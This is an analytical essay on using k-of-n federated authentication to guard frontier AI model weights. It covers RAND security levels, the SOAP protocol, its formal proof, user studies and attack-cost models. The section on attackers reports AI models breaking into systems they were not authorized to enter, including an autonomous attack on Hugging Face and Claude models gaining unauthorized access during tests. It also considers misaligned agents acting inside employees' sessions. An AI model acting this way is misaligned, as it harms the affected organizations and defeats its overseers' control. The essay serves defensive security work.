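# Requiring several independent identity providers before access: does k-of-n federated authentication suit frontier model weights?

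## What is being protected, from whom, and what the proposal is

In federated authentication, one organization relies on another to confirm who is logging in. For example, when someone opens a work tool with a "sign in with Microsoft" button, the tool never sees a password and relies on Microsoft to confirm the person's identity. In a k-of-n version, the organization consults n such services, each from a different company, and lets the person in only if at least k of them agree. The question is whether this rule would be a good way to control access to the weights of frontier AI models (the most capable models of their time) and to the most dangerous commands that an AI company's staff can give.

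### Model weights and the commands that expose them

Model weights are the numbers that make up an AI model. Training adjusts these numbers until the model gives good answers, and a frontier model's weights take up terabytes of storage. RAND (2024), a nonprofit research organization in the United States, focused its report *Securing AI Model Weights* on them because they are the product of everything expensive in a model's development, including data, computing power and improvements in method. A thief who copies the weights avoids paying for that development. He still needs computing power to run the model, which RAND said cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens (about 750 words) in 2024. He also needs the architecture, the structure the numbers fit into, which he might be able to infer from the weights.

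A company can change a leaked password in minutes, but it cannot revoke leaked weights. Copying leaves the original in place, so the owner may not notice the theft. The thief can run the copy on their own machines, where the owner cannot filter its answers or close an account, and anyone who has the copy can make more. RAND counts at least one case, arguably two, in which one of the best models of its day leaked irreversibly, and cites press reports about models from Meta and Mistral.

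A company can keep weights in a few guarded places because the files are bulky and most staff who use a model never need to read them. A later RAND report contrasts weights with algorithmic insights, the design know-how behind AI progress, which spread through code, documents, conversations and people's heads and are far harder to contain.

An operator is a staff member whose account can administer the systems around the weights. Some operator commands are high-risk because a single misuse could expose a model, even if the command doesn't copy the weights. One such command exports a checkpoint, which is a saved copy of the weights. Another switches off monitoring, which hides whatever is done next. Changing the list of people who may approve access is perhaps the worst, because whoever edits the list can add an accomplice, who will then pass every later check with a genuine login. *SL5 Standard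 for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) lets each company decide which commands are sensitive enough to need a second person's approval, with emphasis on those that affect the most capable models or the cryptographic keys protecting them.

### The vocabulary of logging in

Authentication establishes who somebody is, while authorization determines what that person may do. A hotel receptionist who checks a passport authenticates the guest, and a key card that opens room 214 but not room 215 carries the authorization. A check that consults several login services is only authentication. It can make a company very sure that the requester is Alice, but it does not determine whether Alice should be copying a model.

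An identity provider is a service, such as Microsoft or the code-hosting site GitLab, that logs a person in and confirms that login to others. A university registrar similarly confirms to an employer that a graduate studied there.

The provider vouches for a user by issuing an ID token, a short signed message that records who logged in, for which application and when. Any other application should reject the token, and the intended application should reject it once it is too old.

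A digital signature makes the token hard to forge. The provider computes the signature from the message using a secret key, and anyone with the matching public key can check that the signature matches the message. Nobody can produce a valid signature without the secret key, and changing even one character of the message makes the signature invalid.

A session is the period after a login during which a browser or program can act without logging in again. Festival wristbands work the same way. Gate staff check the ticket once, and after that they check only the wristband, no matter who is wearing it.

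A k-of-n rule requires at least k of n named parties to agree. For example, a club has a 2-of-3 rule if its bank pays cheques signed by any two of its three treasurers. Under a 3-of-5 rule, an attacker has to win over three parties, while the rightful owner can lose touch with two and still get in. In general, the attacker needs k parties and the owner can lose n − k. Raising k to n makes an attack hardest, but the owner is then locked out after losing touch with a single party.

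Unlike the club's treasurers, who are separate people and can each refuse, the identity providers in a k-of-n check all vouch for the same person, and none of them judges what that person is doing.

### RAND's scale of attackers and defences

People in the field now rate AI companies on a security scale from RAND. Its researchers interviewed 32 experts from national security agencies, the security industry and AI companies, among others, and listed 38 attack vectors, or distinct ways of getting closer to the weights. These fall into nine categories and range from tricking an employee out of a password, through bribery and tampering by suppliers, to a military takeover of the site. The researchers then sorted attackers into five classes by resources and skill, and defined five security levels, SL1 to SL5, by the class of attacker a system at each level should withstand.

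| Level | Attacker the system should withstand | Who that includes |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Hobbyists; experienced hackers attacking at random |
| SL2 | Professionals making opportunistic, moderate efforts | Individual hackers; capable groups on low-priority jobs |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders | Famous criminal groups, industrial spies, disgruntled employees |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | State-sponsored groups and intelligence agencies |
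| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the very best of those institutions | The handful of operations that the most capable states put first |

SL3 is the first level at which the defender has to assume that the attacker may already work for the organization. RAND leaves insiders out of the threat model for SL2 but calls them one of the biggest risks for a system at that level. SL5 is much more demanding, and its definition is more cautious than the others. It describes a system that "could plausibly be claimed" to thwart most operations by attackers at that level. Thiergart and colleagues describe the SL5 attacker as an operation comparable to 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of anything public, working for years on a budget of up to $1 billion. RAND judged SL5 out of reach in 2024. The SL5 Task Force, the nonprofit effort behind the draft standard, wants companies to be able to reach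 it by 2028 or 2029.

By a simple count, requiring several identity providers would most directly obstruct four of the 38 attack vectors on RAND's list. These four compromise existing credentials through social engineering, password cracking, the use of exposed credentials, and the widening of access that the attacker already has. Another four attack the access-control system itself, which would include the new check. Most of the other thirty bypass the login, while bribery gets through it with a valid account. RAND warns that investment against one category of attack does not make up for gaps in another, and it calls for two independent layers at SL3, four at SL4, and eight at SL5.

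It also warns that a state that has already built its tools and teams pays only the extra cost of using them again, which can be far below the full cost of developing the attack. This matters because analysts often rate a defence by what it would cost to break. Any argument that multiplies the attacker's work by the number of accounts has to allow for this lower cost.

The levels rest on expert judgment. The experts largely agreed on what SL1 and SL2 require but disagreed deeply about SL4 and SL5. Some thought the SL3 measures would hold against any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the strongest states. RAND also presents its lists of measures as neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime, so any level assigned to a company is an estimate.

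### Where the companies stand

On 4 December 2026 the *Financial Times* reported that security reviews put OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3. The rating comes from two people familiar with the matter, and Reuters could not independently confirm the story (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*). Brianna Rosen, who used to work at the White House's National Security Council and has examined both companies' security, told the newspaper that they "are not even fully at Rand SL-3". She proposes isolating systems from outside networks, tightening control of suppliers and restricting employees' access to sensitive information, all of which could slow model development (Mehta, 2026, *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers*). Requiring several identity providers would mainly affect employees'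 access.

Anthropic disputed the assessments because RAND had carried them out without access to its internal systems. This is a fair objection, since a company does not publish all of its defences and an outside reviewer can miss some. But Anthropic had already conceded the larger gap. Faisal writes that the company's August 2026 risk report excluded two groups from the threats its present safeguards are meant to stop: sophisticated insiders, and state attackers using novel chains of zero-day exploits (attacks on flaws still unknown to the software's maker). By Anthropic's account, every other frontier developer falls short in the same way. The commentary *Closing the AI Security Gap* likewise puts frontier companies at roughly SL3.

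The remaining question is whether the two companies fully reach SL3. The news coverage describes SL3 as the level that stops criminals but not governments. It leaves out insiders, whom RAND's definition also includes, so a company slightly short of SL3 may lack enough protection against its own staff.

### The proposal and its three attackers

Under the proposal, an AI company names n identity providers run by separate firms and records in advance which account at each one belongs to each authorized employee. When somebody asks to reach the weights or issue a high-risk command, the company's system requests fresh ID tokens and grants access only if tokens from at least k of the n providers identify the same employee. A thief would therefore need to control k of that employee's accounts. The idea comes from social authentication, in which people check that a contact is genuine by confirming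 that he controls several accounts they already know to be his, and particularly from SOAP, a protocol that does this with ordinary web logins. No AI developer appears to have published a deployment of the scheme for model weights, so the case for it has to rest on analysis and on evidence from related practices. The scheme would operate alongside other controls. RAND's measures already include approval by more than one person and limits on how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights.

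Such a rule seems designed to stop outsiders, who have no access of their own and must steal someone else's. These outsiders need not be states. In September 2026, researchers from Hacktron, a small firm in India, broke into OpenAI with help from Anthropic's model Claude, according to CBS News' *3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic model* (2026). The break-in was part of a bug-hunting program, according to Rao's *AI cybersecurity risks explode as Claude used to break into ChatGPT* (2026), so it is not an example of theft, but it is evidence of how small a capable team can now be.

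An insider attacks with access that the organization gave him. In the spring of 2026, for example, contractors at data-labelling vendors exploited a flaw to obtain an API key, a secret string that lets a program call a service. They used it to reach Anthropic models outside their assigned work, including Mythos Preview, one of the company's most capable. The path stayed open for several weeks, and Anthropic contained it within 90 minutes of learning of it. Nobody took any weights, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. An extra check at login would not have stopped the contractors from using the key once they had it, because a program that presents an API key does not ordinarily log in as a person. An employee who owns all n of his accounts is even harder to stop, because he passes the check legitimately.

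Another potential threat is an AI agent, a model that carries out tasks by itself and may do so with a staff member's credentials, inside sessions that person has opened. Models have already broken into systems that nobody meant them to enter. On 16 July 2026 Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, announced that it had detected an autonomous attack on its infrastructure, and days later OpenAI disclosed that its own models were responsible (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #78*). Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes how Claude models gained unauthorized access to the systems of three organizations during security tests. Those models got in from outside, whereas an agent working in an employee's browser starts inside, and an identity provider may be unable to tell from a valid session whether the employee or the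 agent is acting. Thiergart and colleagues class misaligned or compromised AI models as a distinct form of insider threat and expect much of the defence against states to work against them too, but their first draft contains no measures specific to misaligned models.

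## How social authentication checks a contact through several accounts

Social authentication comes from research on encrypted messaging. Apps such as Signal and WhatsApp encrypt each message so that only its recipient can read it, but the sender's phone has to use the recipient's key, and it gets that key from the company that runs the app. If the key really belongs to an attacker, the encryption protects the message from everyone except him. Social authentication lets people check the key through accounts that their contact holds elsewhere. (Some researchers use the same name for a different practice, in which friends vouch for a user who is locked out.)

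### Why people rarely check a contact's key

When Alice installs Signal, her phone creates a private key and a matching public key. It keeps the private key and sends the public key to Signal's key server with her phone number. Signal texts a code to that number. After Alice types the code into the app, the server gives her public key to anyone who wants to write to her.

*SOAP* (Linker and Basin, 2024) describes two ways an attacker can exploit this. He can get the text message, for example by persuading Alice's phone company to move her number to his SIM card, and then register his own key under her number. Or he can take over the key server and hand out false keys, which lets him intercept and read everything Alice and her contact Bob send each other.

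In the summer of 2022 an attacker obtained such codes by phishing Twilio, the company that verified phone numbers for Signal. For about 1,900 users, the attacker could see either the registration code or that the number had a Signal account. According to Signal's *Twilio Incident*, the attacker searched for three of these numbers, and one of the three users reported that somebody had re-registered their account. Past messages stayed safe because Signal stores them only on the user's device, but anyone who re-registered an account could send and receive new ones. Linker and Basin add that one victim was a prominent journalist, whose contacts received a notice that the key had changed.

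Both apps let users check for this. Each chat has a safety number, which the app computes from the two people's public keys. If Alice and Bob see the same number, they are using the same keys and nobody sits between them. They have to compare the numbers in person or over some other channel they already trust, and most people do this badly. Linker and Basin collect the results of several studies:

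- Without instructions, about 15% to 25% of participants managed to authenticate their contact in person or by phone.
- With instructions, 75% to 80% managed it. In one of the studies, only about half said they would do it again, even after the researchers had explained why it mattered.
- When people compared numbers sent by text message, they missed a mismatch in 40% to 60% of cases, although the researchers had recruited educated, technically confident users and told them to compare.

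These results come from people a researcher had asked to take part, so the share of ordinary chats that anyone has verified is probably much lower. Users can also set a registration lock, a PIN required to move their number to a new key. The lock would stop most attacks through text messages, but it doesn't protect against a compromised key server, and Bob can't see whether Alice has turned it on.

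### Keybase, Brigham Young University and Zoom

Keybase, a service for looking up people's public keys, was the first to put the alternative into practice. Alice signs a statement that she is "alice" on Keybase and "alice99" on Twitter, and posts it in both places. Bob's software fetches the tweet directly, so it doesn't have to trust Keybase's server, and checks the signature. It then lists the accounts it has confirmed and asks Bob whether this is the Alice he wanted. Keybase's documentation, *Server*, acknowledges that an attacker could have broken into both accounts. The scheme also takes Alice some effort and makes public which accounts are hers. Zoom later bought Keybase. The social network Mastodon then dropped support for Keybase proofs because, according to Mastodon's *proofs API methods*, Keybase's development had "stalled entirely" since the purchase.

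A group at Brigham Young University in Utah wanted to spare users from posting their keys themselves. Vaziripour, O'Neill and colleagues had already named the approach in the title of a 2016 workshop paper, *Social Authentication for End-to-End Encryption*. For *I Don't Even Have to Bother Them!*, Vaziripour, Howard and colleagues (2019) built a version of Signal in which users linked their social media accounts and then confirmed a contact by looking at the contact's profiles. They argued that an attacker would have to compromise Signal's server and every one of the social networks. Getting the networks to approve a research app was difficult, so the prototype kept the keys on a separate server and only appeared to post them.

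The group tested it on 21 pairs of participants and surveyed another 421 people online. Checking a contact took 34 seconds on average, and more participants chose social media as their favourite method than chose scanning a code in person or reading numbers over the phone. They also trusted it least, with an average rating of 3.71 in the laboratory against 4.82 for meeting in person. In the survey, the ratings were 3.10 and 4.26. Only 10 of the 42 participants linked two accounts and the rest linked one, which matters more for a scheme that relies on several accounts. The study included no attacks, so it measured convenience but not whether people would notice an impostor.

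Linker and Basin describe Zoom's design for its encrypted calls, which replaced social media with identity providers. An organization names a provider that may vouch for its staff. The Zoom app deposits a fingerprint of the user's key with that provider and requests an ID token that includes the fingerprint. This automates the check, but the provider has to build support for it. Each account also depends on a single provider, which could vouch for a false key on its own.

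### How SOAP works, step by step

SOAP (social authentication protocol) removes both limits. It works with any provider that supports OpenID Connect, the standard behind "sign in with" buttons, and a user can repeat it with as many providers as she likes.

SOAP works without the providers' cooperation because it uses a field in the ordinary login request. The app requesting the login can include a nonce, a random value meant for one use, which the provider copies into the ID token before signing it. SOAP puts a disguised form of the chat's safety number in that field, so the provider signs a token containing both Alice's account name and her disguised safety number.

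Suppose that Alice wants to prove to Bob that she controls a GitLab account.

1. Alice's app generates three random values: a nonce, a salt and a code verifier. It combines the safety number with the salt and runs the result through a hash function, which turns any input into a fixed-length string that nobody can feasibly reverse.
2. The app opens her browser at GitLab's login page. The request carries the salted hash, attached to the nonce in the nonce field. It also carries the nonce alone in a second field called "state", a hash of the code verifier, and the address to which GitLab should send the browser afterwards.
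3. GitLab compares that address with the ones registered for the app. It authenticates Alice, either by password or through a session she already has, and may ask for her consent. It then sends the browser back to the app with the state value and an authorization code, which works like a cloakroom ticket for the token.
4. The app confirms that the state value and the return address match its latest request. It sends GitLab the code together with the code verifier. GitLab hashes the verifier, compares the result with the hash from step 2 and, if they agree, returns the signed ID token.
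5. The app checks who issued the token, which application it is for, whether it has expired, whether it contains the right salted hash and whether the signature is valid. It keeps a record of the nonce and sends the token and the salt to Bob through the chat.
6. Bob's app checks the signature and the expiry time. It then takes the safety number of its own chat with Alice, adds the salt she sent, and computes the hash again. If the result matches the one in the token, and the nonce is not one that Bob's app generated itself, it shows Bob the name of Alice's GitLab account.

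The exchange in step 4 uses an extension called PKCE (Proof Key for Code Exchange). The authorization code travels through the browser, where malicious software might intercept it. PKCE makes the code useless without the verifier, which the app has not sent before this step.

The salt protects Alice's privacy. Without it, GitLab could compute the hashed safety number of any pair of users from their public keys and look for a match. Because only Alice and Bob have the salt, GitLab learns that Alice uses SOAP, in which app and when, but not who she is talking to.

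The comparison in step 6 exposes an eavesdropper. If Eve sits between Alice and Bob, Alice's phone is using one of Eve's keys and Bob's phone another, so their safety numbers differ. Eve can pass on Alice's genuine token, but the hash inside it won't match the one that Bob's app computes. The last check in that step stops Eve from returning a token that Bob had sent her as though it were hers. The hash in that token would match, because both ends of a chat have the same safety number, but Bob's app would recognize its own nonce.

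### Why an attacker's link produces no usable token

Suppose Eve is chatting with Bob and wants to pass as Alice. She needs a token that names Alice's GitLab account and contains the safety number of Eve's chat with Bob. Eve might try to get Alice to obtain this token for her. She can easily write a login request with that number in it and send Alice the link.

Alice may well click it. If she is already logged in, GitLab may issue an authorization code without prompting her. But GitLab sends the code to the app's registered return address, which opens the app on Alice's phone. The app has no record of a request with Eve's state value, so it discards the code and nobody exchanges it for a token.

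Eve could also try the reverse attack, starting a login with the safety number from Alice's chat and signing in with her own account. If Alice's app accepted the result, it would attach Eve's account to Alice's messages. The app discards the response because it never made that request either.

In the attack through a link, Eve wrote the request, so she already has the code verifier and lacks only the authorization code. If she could read the address to which GitLab redirects Alice's browser, she could use the code in it to collect the token, and PKCE would not stop her. SOAP's security therefore depends on keeping that redirect confidential.

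### What the proof establishes

Linker and Basin call the property they want "sender correspondence". A protocol guarantees it to a verifier, for two pseudonyms A and B, if a successful run means that one and the same user sent everything that appears to come from A and everything that appears to come from B. In symbols, for a verifier V and any messages m₁ and m₂:

Linked(V, A, B) ∧ Received(A, m₁) ∧ Received(B, m₂) ⇒ ∃s: Sent(s, A, m₁) ∧ Sent(s, B, m₂)

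In SOAP, A is the public key in the chat and B is the account at the identity provider. The property links the key to the account without establishing who controls them. Bob learns that whoever is writing to him also controls alice99 on GitLab, but he has to know from another source that alice99 is Alice.

Linker and Basin give Let's Encrypt as an example of the same idea outside messaging. This free service issues the certificates websites use to prove their identity. It sends a challenge to the holder of a key, who must return the signed answer through the website's domain. This shows that one party controls both the key and the domain. Linker and Basin propose using SOAP for e-mail, for video calls and as a second factor at login. The login use is the closest to guarding model weights.

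However, sender correspondence is weaker than a login system would want. Linker and Basin show that it implies non-injective agreement, a standard property under which the apparent sender really did send a message but the recipient may accept it more than once. Repeats are harmless when the result is a label on a chat, but an approval to copy a model should count only once, so a system that guards weights would need its own protection against replayed tokens.

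The proof rests on four assumptions:

1. The cryptography works, including TLS, which encrypts web connections, and the Signal protocol, which encrypts the messages.
2. Nobody has stolen the user's credentials at the identity providers.
3. The provider in use still has sole control of its signing keys and its TLS certificates.
4. The messaging app, its keys and the user's browser are free of attackers, and the browser's redirects to the app stay confidential until they expire.

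Beyond these, the attacker has a lot of freedom. He may control the app's key server, read login requests and compromise any provider except the one Alice is using for that run. The proof also assumes very little of users, who may click every link and agree to every request as long as they don't give away their passwords. This is realistic, given how the study participants coped with safety numbers.

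Linker and Basin checked the protocol with Tamarin, a program that other researchers had used on TLS 1.3 and the 5G authentication protocol. To prove a property, Tamarin starts from a violation of that property and searches backwards for a run of the protocol that could lead to it. If Tamarin rules out every such run, the property holds for any number of users and simultaneous sessions. The model includes registration by text message, the key server, browser redirects and OpenID Connect itself, without assuming that OpenID Connect is secure. The model was too large for Tamarin to handle automatically, so Linker and Basin proved nine intermediate results and wrote their own rules to guide the search.

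The proof shows that when Bob's app links Alice's chat key to an account, either the same person controls both or an attacker has compromised the account, the provider, the provider's web domain, the domain that receives the redirect, or the chat key. The model assumes that the cryptography is unbreakable and that the TLS and messaging channels are secure. It covers the protocol, but not the code of any particular app or Bob's judgement about whose account he is looking at.

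The theorem covers one provider at a time, and applying it to each provider in turn gives the claim about several. If Bob's app shows a Microsoft account and a GitLab account, and Alice controls neither, then something on the list must have gone wrong in each run. By default, an attacker must compromise either the phone company or the key server. If a user insists on seeing both accounts, the attacker must also compromise both of them.

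An attacker could get into both accounts by stealing Alice's Microsoft and GitLab passwords, which is presumably far easier than breaking into Microsoft. Linker and Basin sometimes describe the attacker's task as having to compromise "both Microsoft *and* GitLab", which makes it sound harder than it is. A single failure could also compromise both runs, since they use the same phone and browser. The proof establishes that the attacker needs every account, but it doesn't measure how hard each one is to compromise.

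### The prototypes

Linker and Basin built two working versions, both using GitLab and Microsoft as providers. One is a web page of about 500 lines of code, and one of them had a first version running within a day. Alice pastes in her safety number, logs in and gets a link to send to Bob. The other is a modified Signal app for Android, which took one person about three weeks, mostly spent understanding Signal's code. Alice picks the providers from a menu, and her account names appear in the chat without Bob having to do anything.

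For a user who had already logged in and given the app permission, the web version took less than a second with one provider, and the Signal version took less than ten seconds with two. The check therefore takes almost no time, but the employee may also have to do very little. GitLab did not ask for consent again once a user had given it, so a fresh token may show only that a browser with an open session followed a link, whether or not a person was at the keyboard. Tokens typically last between two minutes and two hours, so a token's age is also only a rough guide to when someone was last there.

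Supporting more providers could be harder than it looks from the protocol. Microsoft did not accept the more secure kind of return address for Android apps. Google steered Android developers towards its own software kit, which did not let them set the nonce that SOAP needs. Some providers on a list of five might therefore not work with SOAP.

### How many accounts are enough

SOAP has no k-of-n rule. It shows which accounts a contact has proved they control, and a person decides whether those are the right accounts and whether there are enough of them.

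This weakens the claim that an attacker must compromise every account. Suppose Alice has accounts at Microsoft and GitLab, and Eve has stolen only the Microsoft one. Eve can send Bob a valid Microsoft token, and Bob will notice the missing GitLab account only if he remembers it and cares. Eve therefore has to compromise only as many accounts as Bob insists on, even if Alice has more. Linker and Basin suggest that apps keep a record of the accounts a contact has previously proved they control, which would help when a contact's key suddenly changes, as the journalist's did in the Twilio breach.

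Häring, Grohs and colleagues (2024), in *Can Johnny be a whistleblower?*, tested how people behave when someone impersonates their contacts. Each participant played a whistleblower in an authoritarian state who had to send secret documents to three journalists over Signal. The participants had a trusted business card for each journalist, one with a safety number, one with a code to scan and one with account names to check through SOAP. The government was impersonating all three journalists, so the only safe decision was to send nothing. The researchers simulated the SOAP replies, which might contain an account name with one letter missing, the right name at the wrong provider, or a claim that the journalist had no access to the account just then.

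In a pilot study with nine computer science students, three were deceived because of SOAP. They overlooked a slightly wrong account name or decided that it was close enough. The researchers then redesigned the interface. Users could still type in the account name they expected, but the app marked any reply that differed from the request as a failure and made it harder to send files. The researchers also limited users to a fixed list of providers, so that nobody could invent one with a similar name.

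With the new interface, 1 of 18 participants sent documents to an impostor posing as a journalist because of SOAP. This participant had tapped "mark as verified" before reading the screen and was surprised to see this on the recording afterwards. Another six sent documents for other reasons. Four of them had noticed that something was wrong, but they asked the impostor for the safety number in the same chat and received it.

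The improvement is encouraging, but both groups were small and differed in more than the interface. The pilot used students from a course on usable security, while the main study recruited from a general mailing list, paid participants differently and made the attacker stronger partway through. Häring and colleagues advise real whistleblowers against relying on SOAP for now.

The redesign made the app's rule stricter than SOAP's own by requiring every account the user had asked for to match. The proposed check on model weights would go further and leave the comparison entirely to software, so nobody would have to spot a missing letter or decide whether an excuse was plausible. The company would have to supply the k-of-n rule itself, because the Tamarin proof contains no threshold or stored list of accounts.

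### What has happened since

No messaging company appears to have adopted SOAP. The large ones have chosen key transparency, in which the company records every change of key in a log that outsiders can audit. Meta announced it for Messenger in November 2025 (*Key transparency comes to Messenger*, 2025), and Signal followed on 11 August 2026. *Introducing Automatic Key Verification* (Yen, 2026) explains that each user's app regularly checks that user's entry in the log, while outside auditors make sure that everyone sees the same log. The security company Trail of Bits (2026) runs one of the three auditors. If Signal's server handed out a false key for Alice, her own phone would eventually find it in the log.

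Key transparency requires less of users than SOAP does. Alice doesn't have to log in anywhere, and Bob only has to tap a button. But it detects false keys after the fact, and it addresses a different threat. An attacker who takes over Alice's phone number and registers a new key produces a correct entry in the log. Yen says that users would need further checks to notice a complete account takeover, and Signal's *What is Automatic Key Verification?* says that the feature does not prevent impersonation. Linker and Basin saw the two methods as complementary, and their conference slides list combining SOAP with transparency logs among the next steps.

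The login standard has moved closer to what SOAP needs. Linker and Basin had complained that they were using the nonce field for something it was never meant for, and that users who agreed to "log in" did not know they were also vouching for a key. *OpenID Connect Key Binding 1.0* (Hardt and Heilman, 2026) specifies a proper way to include a public key in an ID token. The provider should tell the user what is happening the first time, and the app has to prove that it holds the matching private key, so a thief gains nothing by copying the token. In one example, Alice proves to Bob, in a messaging or video app, which account is behind her end of the connection. Members approved the draft in a vote that ended on 7 September 2026, making it stable enough for companies to build on, according to the OpenID Foundation's *Public Review Period for Proposed Implementer's Draft of OpenID Federation*.

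Key binding would suit a company's internal systems quite well. The draft forbids an application from showing a key-bound token to anyone outside the organization that runs the application, and a company's login page and weight servers belong to the same organization. Unlike SOAP, key binding works only if the provider supports it. A provider that doesn't is supposed to ignore the request for key binding and may return an ordinary token, so the company's software would have to check each token for the key and refuse any without one.

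## What the attack-cost argument claims, in numbers

According to Linker and Basin, to impersonate Alice to a contact who checks both her accounts, an attacker has to compromise Microsoft, GitLab, and either her phone company or the messaging app's key server. This counts the targets, but the value of the check also depends on how hard each one is to compromise and whether a single attack could compromise several.

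### When an attack succeeds

The claim about Microsoft and GitLab leaves out some of the exceptions in the theorem behind it. To write down the full condition, let each letter stand for something the attacker has taken over:

- M: Alice's private key for the messaging app
- K: the app's key server
- P: her phone company
- B: her browser
- Aᵢ: her account at provider i
- Sᵢ: the signing key of provider i
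- Dᵢ: the web domain of provider i
- Rᵢ: the address to which provider i sends her browser after a login

With ∨ for "or" and ∧ for "and", an attack can succeed if

M ∨ [(K ∨ P) ∧ (B ∨ (for every provider i: Aᵢ ∨ Sᵢ ∨ Dᵢ ∨ Rᵢ))]

M is enough on its own because anyone who holds Alice's private key can write as her in chats that her contacts have already checked. The key never leaves her phone, so stealing it usually means taking over the app as well. Without her key, the attacker has to use K or P to get a false key into the chat, and then needs tokens to go with it. He can collect these one provider at a time or get them all by taking over the browser. With software that reads the browser's redirects, he only needs Alice to click a link for each provider. Linker and Basin add that a compromised browser would make her passwords almost impossible to protect anyway.

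Under the theorem, an attack can work only if something on this list has gone wrong, but one such failure may not be enough for the attack to succeed. For instance, a registration lock would stop most attacks through the phone company. Treating any one failure as enough makes the estimate cautious.

Each provider Alice adds brings another set of the terms with an i, but M, K, P and B still appear only once. The return addresses may share a weakness too. SOAP requires a different address for each provider, because an app that confuses two providers might send one provider's authorization code to the other. But a developer could easily put all these addresses on one domain, and an attacker who took over that domain would receive every redirect.

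For a k-of-n rule, "every provider" becomes "at least k of the n providers". Guarding model weights changes the rest of the condition as well. The company runs the check itself, so the phone company and the key server drop out. The company's own checking system, V, takes the place of M, since an attacker who can alter that system or its list of accounts needs no tokens at all:

V ∨ B ∨ (for at least k providers i: Aᵢ ∨ Sᵢ ∨ Dᵢ ∨ Rᵢ)

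In messaging, an attacker who controls Alice's browser still has to defeat the key server or the phone company. With model weights, controlling the browser is enough, unless the AI company adds another condition such as a second person's approval. Applying the scheme to model weights therefore removes one of the barriers in Linker and Basin's claim.

### What an attack costs

Security analysts often estimate the cost of meeting a condition like this with an attack tree, a diagram that breaks an attack into basic steps. In *Cost-damage analysis of attack trees* (2023), an attack gets past an "or" node by completing any branch below it, and past an "and" node by completing all of them. The minimum cost of getting past an "or" node is therefore the cost of its least costly branch, and for an "and" node it is the sum of the costs of all its branches. *Discovering, quantifying, and displaying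 attacks* (2016) adds the two costs in this way for an attack that needs both an ID and a PIN.

No published model appears to price a k-of-n rule over identity providers, but these rules are enough to derive one. Let c₁ be the cost of obtaining a token at the cheapest provider, c₂ at the next cheapest, and so on. Let s be the cost of the cheapest common cause, meaning one event that defeats the whole check, such as taking over the employee's laptop. The attack then costs

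C(k) = min(c₁ + c₂ + … + cₖ, s)

Suppose, with invented prices, that the three providers cost 10, 20 and 50 to compromise and the laptop costs 25.

| Providers required | Sum of the cheapest | Actual cost with the laptop at 25 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 3 | 10 | 10 |
| 2 of 3 | 30 | 25 |
| 3 of 3 | 80 | 25 |

Requiring three providers instead of two raises the sum from 30 to 80 but doesn't change the actual cost of the attack. A company in this position would do better to secure the laptop. With three providers required, each unit added to the cost of attacking the laptop adds a unit to the cost of the whole attack, until attacking the laptop costs as much as attacking all three accounts.

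Even the sum may overestimate the attacker's effort. Littlewood and Strigini (2004), in *Redundancy and Diversity in Security*, consider an attacker trying to break into several servers. If he has to guess a separate password for each of N servers, his effort is N times as great as for one. If he finds a defect that opens a back door in all of them, the additional servers require almost no extra effort. Between these extremes, one stolen account may contain information that makes the next one easier to steal.

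Adding up attack costs makes most sense when each party has something of its own to lose. *Intercloud* (2026) describes a decentralized economy in which groups of members vote and each member stakes money on behaving honestly. An attacker must bribe more than two-thirds of the members, each with more than that member's stake, so the bribes total more than two-thirds of the value the group protects. An employee's accounts at three providers belong to one person, not to three people with separate stakes.

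*Evaluating the Influence of Multi-Factor Authentication and Recovery Settings* (2024) scores a login that needs several credentials by the hardest of them instead of adding them up. By that method, requiring one, two or three of the example's providers would score 10, 20 and 50 respectively, compared with 10, 30 and 80 by addition. This seems reasonable if the scarce resource is skill, because an attacker who can get past the hardest provider can presumably get past the easier ones. The sum fits better if the attacker has to pay for each account separately. RAND's warning about states that reuse their tools is a reason to prefer the lower figures for the strongest attackers.

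The formula also assumes that an event affects either one provider or all of them. Suppose that the second and third accounts in the example send their password resets to the same mailbox, which costs 12 to break into. Defeating two providers then costs 12. Defeating all three costs 22, which is 12 for the mailbox plus 10 for the cheapest account, but the formula gives 25. In general, the cost of an attack is the cost of the cheapest set of events that together defeat at least k providers.

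*Efficient and Generic Algorithms for Quantitative Attack Tree Analysis* (2022) explains why working up the tree one branch at a time doesn't find this set. When two branches contain the same step, the calculation can count it twice. Finding the smallest successful attack in such a tree is NP-hard, so no known method is fast for every large case. With three or five providers, an analyst can try all the combinations, but listing all the common causes is harder.

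### Why the attacker faces only the weakest k

Under a k-of-n rule, an attacker will choose the k tokens that are cheapest to obtain, so the strongest providers may add no protection. In the example, the provider whose token costs 50 adds no protection under a 2-of-3 rule.

Adding providers can therefore weaken the check. If the company adds a fourth that costs 5 to compromise and still requires two, compromising the two cheapest now costs 15 instead of 30. *The Illusion of Independent Quorums* (He and Yu, 2026) proves a general form of this result. It studies panels of AI agents that vote on changes to computer infrastructure, and counts how many separate faults it would take to mislead enough voters to approve a change. With a fixed number of required votes, adding voters never raises that count, because any set of voters that was enough before is still enough. The same reasoning applies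 to identity providers. To strengthen the check, the company has to raise k or replace a weak provider.

He and Yu also show that one fault can be enough, however many voters there are, if they all rely on the same data. If no fault reaches more than r voters and the rule needs m votes, an attacker needs at least m/r faults, rounded up. Under a 3-of-5 rule, an attacker needs at least three faults if each can reach only one voter, but two may be enough if some can reach two. Discovering another common cause can lower the number of faults needed but never raise it, so an incomplete list of common causes can make the check look stronger than it is.

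The checking software must also count providers correctly. *Preregistered Belief Revision Contracts* (2026) defines a k-of-n rule for statements by validators, in which several signatures from one validator count once. A login system needs the same precaution, because if it counted two tokens from Microsoft as two votes, an attacker could satisfy a 2-of-3 rule with a single stolen account.

### How likely an attack is to succeed

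Nobody publishes a reliable price for breaking into a particular person's Microsoft account, so it may be easier to ask how likely an attacker is to succeed over some period. Littlewood and Strigini argue that probability applies even to deliberate attacks because, although the attacker may know what he is doing, the defender doesn't know who will attack, when or how. The defender's probabilities express how strongly he believes something and are seldom frequencies he could measure.

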